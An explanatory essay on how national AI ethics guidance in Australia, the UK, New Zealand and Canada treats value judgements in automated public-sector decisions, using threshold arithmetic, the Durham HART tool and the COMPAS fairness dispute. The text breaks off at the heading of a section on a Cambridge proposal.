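# How National AI Ethics Guidance Handles Value-Laden Automated Decisions

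## What makes an automated decision value-laden?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or case made by software, or by an official relying on a software recommendation. Public bodies use such decisions to sort benefit claims, tax returns, visa applications and reports of crime. Since the late 2010s, governments have published principles, charters, frameworks and directives on the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI), most of which apply to the public sector. Many of the decisions this guidance covers depend on choices that reasonable people disagree about, and that someone usually makes long before the case arises. One such choice is how many honest claimants an agency may investigate to catch one more fraudster.

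Software provides decision support when an official makes the final decision. Jamie Grace, a law lecturer at Sheffield Hallam University, described an example in written evidence for *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, a 2019 review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethics in public office. Police in Kent were testing EBIT, a system that recommended whether to investigate a reported crime, and a team of specialist officers then decided. Other decisions are fully automated. A 2017 contract notice in the same evidence describes HM Passport Office's plan to automate low-risk applications so that its examiners could spend their time on the others. The line between the two can blur, since a busy officer may simply follow the recommendation. Grace urged police forces to check whether supposedly advisory scores have an undue influence.

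### Ends, means and balance

University of Cambridge researchers Rune Nyrup, Jess Whittlestone and Stephen Cave gave the Committee on Standards in Public Life a definition of value judgements that fits both kinds of decision. They define a value judgement as a practical judgement about the ethical worth of a course of action, including which ends to pursue, which means are acceptable, and how to balance competing moral considerations. In their example of a health service, getting the best overall health from a fixed budget is a worthwhile end, but withdrawing all care from the patients least likely to recover is not an acceptable way to achieve it, even if it improved overall health. Some rationing is still necessary, and how far to trade efficiency against equity in a particular case is a question of balance.

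A decision is value-laden when it depends on at least one value judgement, stated or not. Suppose a hospital sets software to maximise overall health outcomes, but nobody thinks to restrict how it does so. The software may shift resources from gravely ill patients to people with mild complaints, who are easier to cure. Anyone who endorses this result must find that shift acceptable, even though no programmer wrote that down.

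Many value judgements are uncontroversial; hardly anyone objects to paying benefits to the people entitled to them. A value is contested when reasonable people in the same society disagree about it, or about how much it should weigh against other values. Nyrup and colleagues regard voting, public consultation and the courts as the institutions that decide which contested value judgements may bind everybody, and they propose that public bodies should not automate value judgements.

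### Where values enter a screening system

A benefits agency that receives more claims than its staff can check may want software to pick out the suspicious ones. It must first choose a goal, which could be to recover the most money, find the most irregular claims, or correct mistakes of every kind, including payments that are too low. Investigators would look at different people depending on the goal. Nyrup and colleagues give an example from policing. A system that directs officers to wherever they will secure the most successful prosecutions may favour street crime over financial fraud, simply because fraud is harder to detect and prosecute. This priority would not be visible on a map of recommended patrol areas.

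Developers then need something they can measure. In the agency's files, an "irregular claim" will usually be one that an investigator examined and found faulty. Fraud that nobody looked for is recorded as an honest claim, and the "irregular" label may cover both a forgotten change of address and a forged identity. Criminal courts have a similar problem because they want to know who will commit another crime, while developers have records of whom the police arrested again. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson discusses work by the statisticians Johndrow and Lum, who treat rearrest as an imperfect proxy that carries systemic bias against Black people. When developers select a proxy, they also decide whose errors, and whose past decisions about where to look, the system will inherit.

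The choice of data can also make an automated decision value-laden. In machine learning, software derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote, so the rule depends heavily on which examples are used. The Royal College of Physicians warned the Committee on Standards in Public Life that a skin-cancer tool trained mostly on fair-skinned patients may be less likely to diagnose dark-skinned patients correctly. A developer who uses such data because nothing better exists has accepted worse service for some people in order to have the tool. Johnson describes a more general problem, which is that all machine learning relies on the assumption that the future will be like the past, so its predictions will reflect past injustice.

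A trained model usually gives each claim a score, which estimates the probability that the claim is irregular. Someone still has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is and how high the score must be before the agency acts.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are irregular, and its developers offer two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
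|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims caught | 400 | 250 |
| Irregular claims missed | 100 | 250 |
| Regular claims wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 200 |
| Regular claims left alone | 8,500 | 9,300 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 150 more irregular claims and puts 800 more blameless people under investigation. The error costs, c_FN and c_FP, are the relative harms that someone assigns to missing an irregular claim and to wrongly flagging a regular one. The low threshold does less harm only if 150 × c_FN is greater than 800 × c_FP, so missing one irregular claim must be worse than about 5.3 false flags (800/150). Even if two officials agree on every number in the table, one who thinks of a false flag as a short phone call will probably choose the low threshold, while one who thinks of it as six weeks without rent money will probably choose the high one.

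Choosing the threshold by accuracy still involves a value judgement. The high threshold produces 450 mistakes and the low one 1,100, so they classify 95.5 and 89 per cent of claims correctly. But counting mistakes treats both kinds as equally bad, which is a rather odd judgement, since a system that flagged nobody would make only 500 mistakes and classify 95 per cent of claims correctly.

The same reasoning yields a rule for a single claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is irregular. Flagging it may harm an honest claimant, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving it alone may let an irregular claim through, at an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the less harmful course when

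p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is as bad as a false flag, the agency should flag claims that are at least 50 per cent likely to be irregular. If a miss is as bad as nine false flags, the threshold should be 10 per cent. At the break-even ratio of 5.33, the threshold is 1/6.33, or about 16 per cent. In the table, 150 of the 950 claims between the two thresholds are irregular, which is also about 16 per cent.

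The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold t implies that the ratio of c_FP to c_FN is t/(1 − t). An agency that leaves the threshold at 50 per cent because that is the software's default acts as if the two mistakes were equally bad, whether or not anyone there believes it. An agency that picks the high threshold because it can afford only 450 investigations has in effect based the ratio on its staffing budget.

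The same arithmetic applies when doctors decide whom to treat. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, in *BMC Medicine*, includes a table that assigns a loss to each of four outcomes: 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. Intervening therefore reduces the loss by 80 for each sick patient and adds 5 for each healthy one, so it is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 5/85, about 6 per cent. (The benefits formula covers the simpler case where correct decisions carry no loss.) Millard and Flach (2025), writing about evaluating such models, likewise hold that the right threshold depends on the relative value of correct positive and correct negative classifications.

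An agency can measure parts of these costs, such as its average overpayment, the hours an investigation takes, and perhaps the share of wrongly flagged claimants who fall behind with their rent. But somebody has to decide how much public money should count as equal to a week of an innocent person's anxiety, because no dataset contains that figure. The formula also assumes that a false flag harms every claimant equally, which is doubtful when some have savings and others have none.

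### Durham's unequal errors

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, deliberately treated some errors by its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) as worse than others. Researchers installed HART there in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. Custody officers used it to help them judge whether a suspect would offend again (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). A high-risk forecast meant a serious offence within two years, moderate risk meant some other offence, and low risk meant none. The developers built the model from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, using 34 predictors, most of them about past offending. A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that dealt with the offence out of court and tried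 to prevent another.

HART used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and lets an organisation set how heavily each kind of error counts relative to the others. The most important error to avoid was forecasting low risk for someone who went on to commit a serious offence. Weighting a model against that error also raises its other forecasts. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* described the outlook as cautious, with suspects more likely to be placed in the medium or high group. As a result, a suspect wrongly rated high instead of moderate could lose the chance to join Checkpoint.

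Many people would defend that choice, since the victim of a missed violent offender suffers far more than a suspect who goes to court in the ordinary way. That difference supports giving more weight to dangerous misses, but it doesn't settle whether one is worth five over-cautious forecasts or fifty. In ALGO-CARE, their checklist for police forces, Oswald and colleagues ask any force that takes a precautionary approach to false negatives to consider its justification. Grace went further in his evidence to the Committee on Standards in Public Life. He wanted policymakers to be open about which of two types of accuracy a tool should be designed for. Sensitivity means catching as many dangerous people as possible and tolerating more false alarms, while specificity gives more weight to avoiding false alarms.

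Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a tool like HART, because forecasters with similar accuracy can make quite different mistakes. Oswald and colleagues report that when researchers tested HART on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013, its forecasts were right 62.8 per cent of the time overall, but for only 52.7 per cent of the people who went on to commit serious offences. In a later pilot it was right 53.8 per cent of the time, against 52.2 per cent for custody officers, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Early results in Durham showed that officers avoided both extremes, forecasting moderate risk for 61.4 per cent of suspects, and agreed with the model only 55.5 per cent of the time.

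The force kept using HART until 2021. *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, by the campaign group Fair Trials, reports that the force profiled more than 12,000 people. It also quotes a warning about postcodes: if police concentrate on the areas with the highest forecasts, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will feed into the next version of the model. Durham said it stopped because of the expense of constantly refining the model to meet ethical and legal oversight.

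### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

How a system treats different groups is a separate choice. The best-known dispute about it concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American judges consult on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared more than 7,000 COMPAS scores with rearrests over the following two years. As Johnson recounts, the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. On this view, fairness requires that race not affect the chance of a false flag for people who will not reoffend, or the chance of detection for people who will.

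Tom Sterkenburg notes in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025 version) that later work found COMPAS to satisfy another criterion, under which people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. This criterion is also reasonable, because without it a judge would need to know a defendant's race to interpret a "high risk" score.

An imperfect tool cannot meet both demands when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the police rearrest a larger share of one group than of the other. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants each. The police will rearrest 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 60 per cent of the people who will be rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested.

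- In group A it flags 500 people, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. The 200 come from 500 people who will stay out of trouble, a false positive rate of 40 per cent.
- In group B it flags 200 people, 120 correctly and 80 wrongly. The 80 come from 800 people who will stay out of trouble, a rate of 10 per cent.

A flag carries the same meaning in both groups, yet an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to receive one. The general relation follows from the definitions. If b is the base rate, s the share of future rearrests that the tool catches, and v the share of flags that prove correct, then

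false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s.

If a tool's flags are correct equally often in each group, and it catches the same share of each group's reoffenders, then its false positive rates must differ when the groups' base rates of reoffending differ. A developer can equalize the false positive rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but then either flags are correct more often in one group than in another, or the tool misses a larger share of one group's reoffenders. Johnson points out that this applies to any way of deciding, including a judge working without software. The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests rather than crimes.

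Mathematical proofs show that someone must choose between the standards, but not which one to choose. People who want equal false positive rates argue that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous adds to the disproportionate harm the justice system already does them. Defenders of risk scores reply that judges might be even more biased without them. Nyrup and colleagues thought the deeper fault was that nobody had made this judgement explicit until journalists audited the results, even if someone could justify keeping the scores comparable despite the unequal errors.

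### Could an algorithm be free of values?

Philosophers disagree about how extensively values shape automated decisions. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in ways similar to human decisions, because designing them requires trade-offs that reflect values. Biddle finds these trade-offs throughout development, including in how developers frame the problem, select data, balance accuracy against explainability, choose a fairness measure and the form of the output, and decide how much to disclose about the finished product.

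Johnson thinks that even a superhuman engineer, indifferent to profit and every other worldly pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm, so engineers' failings cannot be the only source of an algorithm's values. Any finite set of records fits indefinitely many general rules, so the engineer needs assumptions that the records do not contain. Defenders of a "value-free ideal" in science accept this, but want to admit only epistemic values, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, which serve the search for truth.

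Johnson's first argument, which she develops from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that nobody can separate those values from social ones. The seemingly neutral preference for theories that agree with accepted ones helps to keep women out of view where accepted theories have already done so, and anyone who defends that preference will end up appealing to social considerations. A preference for simplicity can also bring in social values. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with one recommended dose for both sexes. The trials had taken male metabolism as the standard. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were receiving nearly twice the dose they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning.

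Johnson also relies on inductive risk, the chance of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson applies this to software that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 70 per cent would be a nuisance in a system that switches on office lights, but intolerable in a self-driving car. The benefits threshold is a numerical example of the same problem.

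Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The maker of COMPAS could say something similar, since its guide for practitioners places the score at the assessment stage and leaves interpretation and planning to the people handling the case. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability of 0.7 means accepting that 0.7 is correct, which could also be a serious mistake. Defenders of the ideal deny that stating a degree of confidence amounts to accepting anything. Johnson does not settle the point, but argues that reporting only probabilities would do little to save the ideal. Most systems in use go on to classify people, and studies show that risk scores sway judges.

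Sterkenburg agrees that value-laden choices are unavoidable in practice but finds some of the reasoning too quick. He mainly objects to the attempt to erase the distinction between epistemic and social values, and he focuses on the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns training data into a model. The assumptions it needs may just be beliefs about the subject. Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits in 1989. To make it more accurate, they designed it around the knowledge that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts. Some general learning rules also have mathematical guarantees that do not depend on any social setting. Learning from experience has no ultimate justification, but that does not give social values a role, since they could not supply one either.

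Even so, the researchers who built the digit-reading network made choices that were not required by the pursuit of truth. They measured error by squared differences because their training method could not work with a plain count of mistakes, and they had to choose how to set the network's starting values. Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical convenience counts among the ethical and social values Johnson has in mind. He also concedes that designing the algorithm is hard to separate from formulating the problem in real projects.

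The dispute is narrower for public administration than it first appears, because an agency's goal, error costs and threshold all lie outside the part of the process Sterkenburg defends. He accepts that values plainly enter through the choice of problem and training data, and sets those choices aside. He thinks the argument from inductive risk applies most naturally to the decision that a model is good enough to use, but he does not examine that argument, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest. His paper is more useful against the idea that every design choice deserves the same suspicion because everything in machine learning is value-laden. A claimant, for example, has much more reason to care about the threshold than about how a network's initial weights were drawn.

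### Built-in values and discretion

A built-in value is a value judgement that someone fixes in a system's goal, data, threshold or rules before anyone decides an individual case. For example, an official who decides that a system should treat one missed fraud as worse than five false flags builds in a value that applies to everyone the system assesses. Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes in an individual case. A benefits officer uses discretion when she excuses a late form because the claimant's mother has just died.

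Officials' discretion and built-in values can exist side by side. HART left custody officers their discretion. Oswald and colleagues stress that officers often had information the model lacked, because it used only Durham's own records, and that they had to apply their own judgement to each suspect. But the cost ratio was still a built-in value that shaped every forecast the officers read, and disregarding one forecast did not change the ratio for the next suspect. A system can also contain built-in values where officials have no discretion. A statute may fix exactly who is entitled to a benefit without specifying how suspicious a claim must look before someone investigates it.

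Discretion can reduce the effects of a built-in value, but often in only one direction. Under the high threshold, the benefits agency's investigators see 450 flagged claims. With care and enough time, they may clear all 200 people the software flagged wrongly, but they don't see the 250 irregular claims it missed.

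## What have governments published, and does it say that values are built into systems?

Officials who commission a screening system can often consult national guidance, meaning documents in which a government or official national body tells others how to use AI ethically. Some guidance binds the agencies that receive it, and some is only advice. It also varies in whether it makes clear that picking a threshold or a definition of fairness means choosing between contested values.

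### From voluntary principles to binding directives

The status of a text can change after publication, as it has in Australia. The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) are eight short statements on subjects such as fairness, privacy and contestability, and were voluntary for businesses and public bodies. The government now describes them in the past tense. Its newer advice for industry, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), contains six practices, which the centre condensed from the ten "guardrails" of a voluntary safety standard. On a web page introducing the practices, also titled *Guidance for AI Adoption*, the Australian Government describes them as still in line with the 2019 principles.

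The old principles have gained force inside the public service. The second version of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It sets mandatory requirements for most federal departments and agencies, including an impact assessment for their uses of AI (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). Agencies can meet the assessment requirement by using a tool, with instructions written by the Digital Transformation Agency, in which teams judge each project against the eight principles. APS Academy's *AI Ethics Principles*, a training page for Australian public servants updated in July 2026, still lists all eight for all staff.

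The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* turns seven principles into tasks for project teams, ending its chapter on each principle with recommended actions. Most of it is advice, mixed with reminders of legal duties under equality and data protection law. The current version, quoted below, is dated 18 December 2025. Officials first published the framework in 2016 and had last revised it in 2020, according to the UK Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). They consulted more than 100 users across government for the new version and planned a further update in the first half of 2026. An earlier text, the UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making*, covers both full automation and decision support. Officials last updated it in November 2023, and the newer framework does not list it among its related resources.

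The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* appeared in July 2020 and now has 29 signatories, including the police, the tax authority and the Ministry of Social Development. Each agency rates its own algorithms by the likelihood and severity of unintended harm, and applies the charter's commitments where the risk is high. Inland Revenue's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* shows that the tax authority still counts the charter as part of its data governance. The government has since added its *Public Service AI Framework* as part of its July 2025 AI strategy, and expressly calls the framework "not binding".

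Canada went further than New Zealand with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments. Johniel Bocacao, who wrote a master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington (Bocacao (2026), in *Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*), compares the two countries on a web page titled *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*. Both countries require explanations, human oversight and peer review, but Canadian officials also specified what counts as a sufficient explanation and which experts may carry out a review, and they require stronger safeguards for systems with a higher impact level. They have reviewed the directive four times. In New Zealand, consultants reviewed the Algorithm Charter in 2021. Bocacao sorts their recommendations into seven groups, of which the government has completed two and shown no public sign of progress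 on three others.

New Zealand's charter does go further than Canada's directive on one point. Agencies that signed it promised to engage with affected communities and to bring an indigenous perspective into the design of algorithms. The directive does not require an indigenous perspective, and it calls for community engagement only when an impact assessment shows a need. The binding directive therefore offers more on procedure, while the unenforceable charter offers more on values. This may be because an auditor can easily check whether a department published an assessment but would struggle to check whether it had adopted a perspective.

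Some guidance is written for companies or lawmakers. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2019 with a second edition in 2020, is a voluntary template that companies can adapt to their own business. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a group of experts set up by the federal government, delivered an opinion in 2019 with recommendations to lawmakers. Such an opinion has no legal force until a parliament or ministry acts on it.

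Much of the vocabulary comes from international texts. New Zealand drew the five principles of its public service framework from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the European Union's 2019 expert guidelines offered similar templates for national guidance.

### Values as bias to remove

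Some government guidance treats values as bias to be removed from systems. In its 2023 framework, the UK Government tells departments to assemble a diverse team to "spot and counter prejudices, bias and discrimination". It also recommends good datasets, an equality impact assessment, and "bounties" for outsiders who find discriminatory elements in a system. New Zealand's charter likewise commits agencies, under the heading of data, to "identifying and managing bias". The New Zealand Government adds that algorithms can reduce the risk of human biases entering public administration.

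This wording suits many real faults. A skin-cancer tool that works poorly on dark skin has a defect that nobody wants, and better training images would help correct it. But the language of bias implies that there is a correct result, which prejudice has distorted and a careful team can restore. The benefits agency's threshold has no such correct setting. Even with perfect records and unprejudiced investigators, the agency would have to choose between the low threshold, with more false flags, and the high one, with more misses. An official who searches both options for bias will find none, and may conclude that the system is neutral.

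In the last chapter of the 2023 framework, the UK Government urges "an understanding of the trade-offs" but doesn't name any. A reading list cites a review of bias by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, for the point that senior decision-makers need to understand the trade-offs that come with an algorithm. This comes close to the question of values built into systems, but an official has to follow the reference to find out what it means.

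### Values as goods that everyone shares

Other passages treat values as things that people already agree on and a system should respect. The usual phrase is "human-centred values", which is the second of Australia's eight principles and one of the five in New Zealand's public service framework. The Australian Government says its principle aims to ensure that AI systems are "aligned with human values", and lists human rights, diversity, autonomy and the environment. In its 2025 framework, the UK Government wants automated outputs to align with the public interest, human rights and democratic values.

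Such statements do exclude some systems. The Australian Government names deception, unfair manipulation and unjustified surveillance as threats to autonomy, and an agency could hardly reconcile a secret loyalty score with that list. It also asks organisations to identify and justify a system's objectives, which directly concerns the choice of goal. It permits interference with some rights when that is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, so someone will have to balance one good against another. But it does not suggest that sensible people might strike that balance differently.

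The two benefits officials who disagreed about the harm of a false flag could both sincerely endorse human-centred values, but doing so would give neither of them a reason to change the threshold. One would be thinking of the taxpayers and claimants who lose when money is misdirected, and the other of the innocent people under investigation.

Signatories to New Zealand's charter promise to embed "a Te Ao Māori perspective", meaning a Māori view of the world, in the development and use of algorithms, consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The passage is unusual because it specifies whose values should shape a system. It also makes little sense unless an algorithm can have a perspective, so the charter comes closer to recognising built-in values here than in its remarks on bias.

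But they provided little help with carrying it out. The New Zealand Government sets aside Māori data sovereignty, the claim of Māori to authority over their own data, as too complex for the charter. The 2021 review suggested working with Māori data experts on more detailed guidance. Bocacao reports that the organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga has since written its own model of Māori AI governance and called for an urgent overhaul of the charter to match it.

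### Values as choices that someone must make

The Australian Government's *5. Fairness*, a chapter of the guidance that officials read as they fill in an impact assessment, acknowledges the choice most plainly. It says that definitions of fairness sometimes conflict and that "people may disagree on what is fair". It distinguishes individual fairness, which means treating similar individuals similarly, from group fairness, which means similar outcomes across demographic groups. Because different approaches "involve different trade-offs and value judgments", it asks each team to record which definition it has adopted and why. An official who had read this chapter would have understood the COMPAS dispute as one between two defensible standards.

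Australian wording on fairness has changed considerably since 2019, when the principle was only that AI systems should not involve or result in unfair discrimination. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which the federal, state and territory governments agreed, requires agencies to work out what fairness means in the context of each use. This leaves room for a choice but doesn't mention disagreement. The later guidance does both. The wording probably changed because each text was closer to the practical work than the one before, and was written with officials in mind who would have to state on a form how they would measure fairness.

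Even this guidance covers only part of the problem, because it addresses only fairness between people and groups. The benefits agency's low threshold wrongly flags 1,000 of 9,500 honest claimants, or 10.5 per cent, and the high threshold wrongly flags 200, or 2.1 per cent. At either threshold, the system passes a test of equal false positive rates if the rate is the same for every ethnic group. A team could therefore choose a definition of fairness, defend it well and satisfy it exactly without asking whether one honest claimant in ten is too many to investigate.

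The UK framework of 2025 contains all three ways of writing about values. The UK Government tells teams to mitigate bias and align outputs with democratic values, and asks them to define what fairness means in their project. In an example close to the benefits case, it suggests that the most relevant interpretation of fairness for flagging fraudulent claims "may be equal error rates between groups". For access to research grants, proportional access may matter more. These suggestions are sensible, but a hurried reader could take the first as an official answer to a question on which people disagree.

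The framework's passage on fairness metrics reads more like technical advice. The UK Government lists two measures among those a team might use. Demographic parity requires the same proportion of each group to receive a given outcome, and equalised odds compares groups by their true-positive and false-positive rates. It remarks that each metric has strengths and weaknesses, that research may uncover better ones, and that teams should read current research to find the most appropriate. Some simple algebra shows why research cannot make the decision for them. Let b be the share of a group's claims that are irregular, s the share of irregular claims that the system flags, and f the share of regular claims that it flags. The share of the group that it flags is then

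b × s + (1 − b) × f.

If equalised odds holds, s and f are the same for groups A and B, and the gap between the shares flagged in the two groups is

(b_A − b_B) × (s − f).

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, which happens only if the groups have the same share of irregular claims or if s equals f. If s equals f, the system flags honest and irregular claims equally often and is useless. Suppose 50 per cent of group A's claims and 20 per cent of group B's are irregular, s is 60 per cent and f is 10 per cent. The system then flags 35 per cent of group A's claims and 20 per cent of group B's. A perfect system would widen the gap, flagging 50 per cent and 20 per cent. No future metric will remove this conflict, because it follows from the definitions of the two standards. A team has to decide which standard matters more for its service, but a reader of the framework would not learn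 that the two can conflict.

The UK Government's broadest acknowledgement that values are built into systems appears in a list of things to watch once a system is running. It asks teams to think about how a tool "could inadvertently embed a particular worldview", which goes beyond fairness and applies to goals, data and thresholds. But "inadvertently" makes this sound accidental, and the instruction comes after the system has been designed. Durham's developers deliberately treated one kind of error as worse than another before any custody officer saw a forecast. Elsewhere in the framework, the government does ask teams to reflect on the limits of their own perspective while they plan, to record their design assumptions, and to treat trade-offs between principles with care.

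British officials learn to treat a worldview embedded in a system as a risk, while New Zealand's agencies have promised to embed one. These positions are compatible if the British object only to values that enter unnoticed. Neither government explains how an agency should decide which worldviews belong in a system.

| Document | Status | Passage | How it treats values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: AI Ethics Principles, 2019 | Voluntary; still used in federal impact assessments | "aligned with human values" | Shared goods |
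| Australia: national assurance framework, 2024 | Joint framework of federal, state and territory governments | "Define fairness in context" | Shared goods, with room for a choice |
| Australia: fairness guidance | Advice on completing an impact assessment | "different trade-offs and value judgments" | Choices, on fairness only |
| UK: automated decision-making framework, 2023 version | Guidance for departments | "spot and counter prejudices, bias and discrimination" | Bias |
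| UK: Data and AI Ethics Framework, 2025 version | Guidance that restates some legal duties | "inadvertently embed a particular worldview" | Bias, shared goods and choices |
| New Zealand: Algorithm Charter, 2020 | Promise by 29 agencies | "identifying and managing bias" | Bias, plus a commitment to a Māori perspective |
| New Zealand: Public Service AI Framework | Not binding | "Human-centred values" | Shared goods |

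Australia's 2019 principles, the British framework of 2023 and New Zealand's charter do not address whether reasonable people disagree about what these values require. The fairness guidance in all three countries also omits the harm that different errors cause. British and Australian teams learn from it to compare groups, but not to decide how many false flags they would accept to catch one more irregular claim. All three countries are English-speaking and have similar legal traditions, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

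### What surveys of guidelines have counted

Researchers have compared much larger collections of documents, usually to see whether the world is converging on one set of principles. Anna Jobin and colleagues found that 84 documents typically included transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues identified eight themes, including the promotion of human values, in 36 documents. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) describe both studies in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* and warn that a search for consensus can hide important differences and omissions.

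Schiff and colleagues looked for those differences. One of the researchers was Justin Biddle, the philosopher who argued that machine-learning systems are value-laden. They kept 112 of 224 candidate documents, which came from 25 countries and were published between January 2016 and July 2019. Two people independently scored each document on 25 ethical topics, giving 0 for an absent topic, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion, then reconciled their scores. The researchers also recorded how much outsiders took part in writing each document and how closely it engaged with law.

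Documents from governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than those from companies, engaged more with law, and were drafted more openly. Companies favoured problems that seem to have technical fixes, such as algorithmic bias and transparency. Non-governmental organisations covered a wider range, including accountability and misinformation, while public bodies concentrated on unemployment and economic growth. A focus on bias therefore suits an organisation that hopes to solve its ethical problems through engineering, and a government that adopts this focus may come to share that hope.

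A smaller study by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, analysed 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019 (14 by public bodies, 14 by experts and 12 by companies). Thirteen of the public bodies' guidelines called for AI to be aligned with human, societal or ethical values, compared with six of the companies' and four of the experts'. Such language was thus nearly universal in public bodies' guidelines well before the latest British and Australian texts. Experts more often wrote about responsibility, accountability and the means to contest a decision.

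Rudschies and colleagues also show that counting documents can exclude a principle many of them contain. Ten public and nine expert documents singled out freedom, but no company did, so freedom appeared in 19 of 40 documents, just short of a majority. (Five companies did mention human rights in general, which include freedom.) A researcher who defined the core of AI ethics as whatever most documents contain would leave freedom out because the companies didn't single it out. Earlier reviews had also produced different cores, and justice and fairness was the only principle that all of them included.

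These studies are limited as evidence about built-in values. They coded which topics a document covered, so a document that describes fairness as a contested choice can receive the same score as one that simply demands it. With only 14 public documents in the smaller sample, a single document shifts the result by about seven percentage points. Both samples end in 2019 and therefore exclude the Australian fairness guidance and the current British framework.

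### How one word can cover different demands

Two organisations can endorse the same principle and still want incompatible things. Schiff and colleagues point out that the organisations may interpret a value differently, rank it differently against other values, or disagree about who should protect it. The COMPAS dispute was about interpretation. ProPublica's reporters and the score's defenders could all have signed a declaration in favour of fairness without resolving their disagreement.

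Officials who accept the same principles can also disagree about how to rank them. The UK framework's seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and Australia's eight in 40,320. No single order suits every case, since privacy matters more in a medical database than in a map of potholes. Officials who rank the principles identically for one system may therefore rank them differently for the next, which reduces their agreement further.

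Rudschies and colleagues draw on value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine human goods, some of which may not be comparable on a single scale. They cite the political theorist George Crowder, who concludes that a wide range of rankings of these goods can be legitimate and reasonable. If he is right, two agencies could choose different thresholds without either making a mistake.

As a remedy, they propose that governments, experts, companies and the public debate the principles on moral grounds alone, so that claims based on self-interest drop out and a social consensus can form. The case for excluding self-interest is persuasive, since a company's reluctance to mention contestability may be partly due to the cost of handling complaints. But their own pluralism gives reason to doubt that a consensus will form. If reasonable people can rank genuine goods differently, an honest debate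 free of self-interest may still end in disagreement, and somebody will need the authority to decide because the agency needs its threshold by the end of the month.

### Is the general wording deliberate?

Vague guidance can reasonably be defended. Guidance for the whole of government has to stay general because no single trade-off between missed cases and false flags could suit both benefit fraud and breast-cancer screening. The civil servants who write it also have no mandate to settle contested values for everyone else. Broad wording leaves those questions to parliaments, ministers and courts, which normally resolve them in a democracy. On this view, a framework that set the weight every agency must give to an innocent person's anxiety would be much more alarming than one limited to general support for fairness.

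The generality appears to be intended. The Australian Government says its 2024 framework sets foundations instead of technical detail so that each jurisdiction can develop policies to fit its own laws and circumstances. The New Zealand Government expects its charter to apply differently to each signatory. So many governments or agencies could not easily have agreed on either text if it had specified how much weight to give each kind of error.

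The defence is weaker on who then makes the choice. The UK Government wrote its 2025 framework mainly for the people who design, build and run projects, such as developers, analysts and project managers. If they are told that fairness depends on context, the decision will probably fall to whoever configures the model, not to parliament. The 2023 framework does assume that a minister agrees to every significant automated decision. But a minister can weigh a threshold only if someone presents it as a choice, and an official who has learned to look for bias may not see it as one.

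Guidance can be written in general terms and still address the choice of values. The Australian fairness guidance, for example, does not impose a definition of fairness, but it tells officials that choosing one involves a value judgement.

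## Does any guidance reserve value judgements for people?

Guidance can tell officials that a choice involves a value judgement without saying who should make it. *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated*, which Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave submitted to the Committee on Standards in Public Life in 2019, argues most directly for leaving these judgements to people. Australia, Germany and Finland have similar official rules, but these cover officials' discretion rather than value judgements in general.

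### The Cambridge proposal

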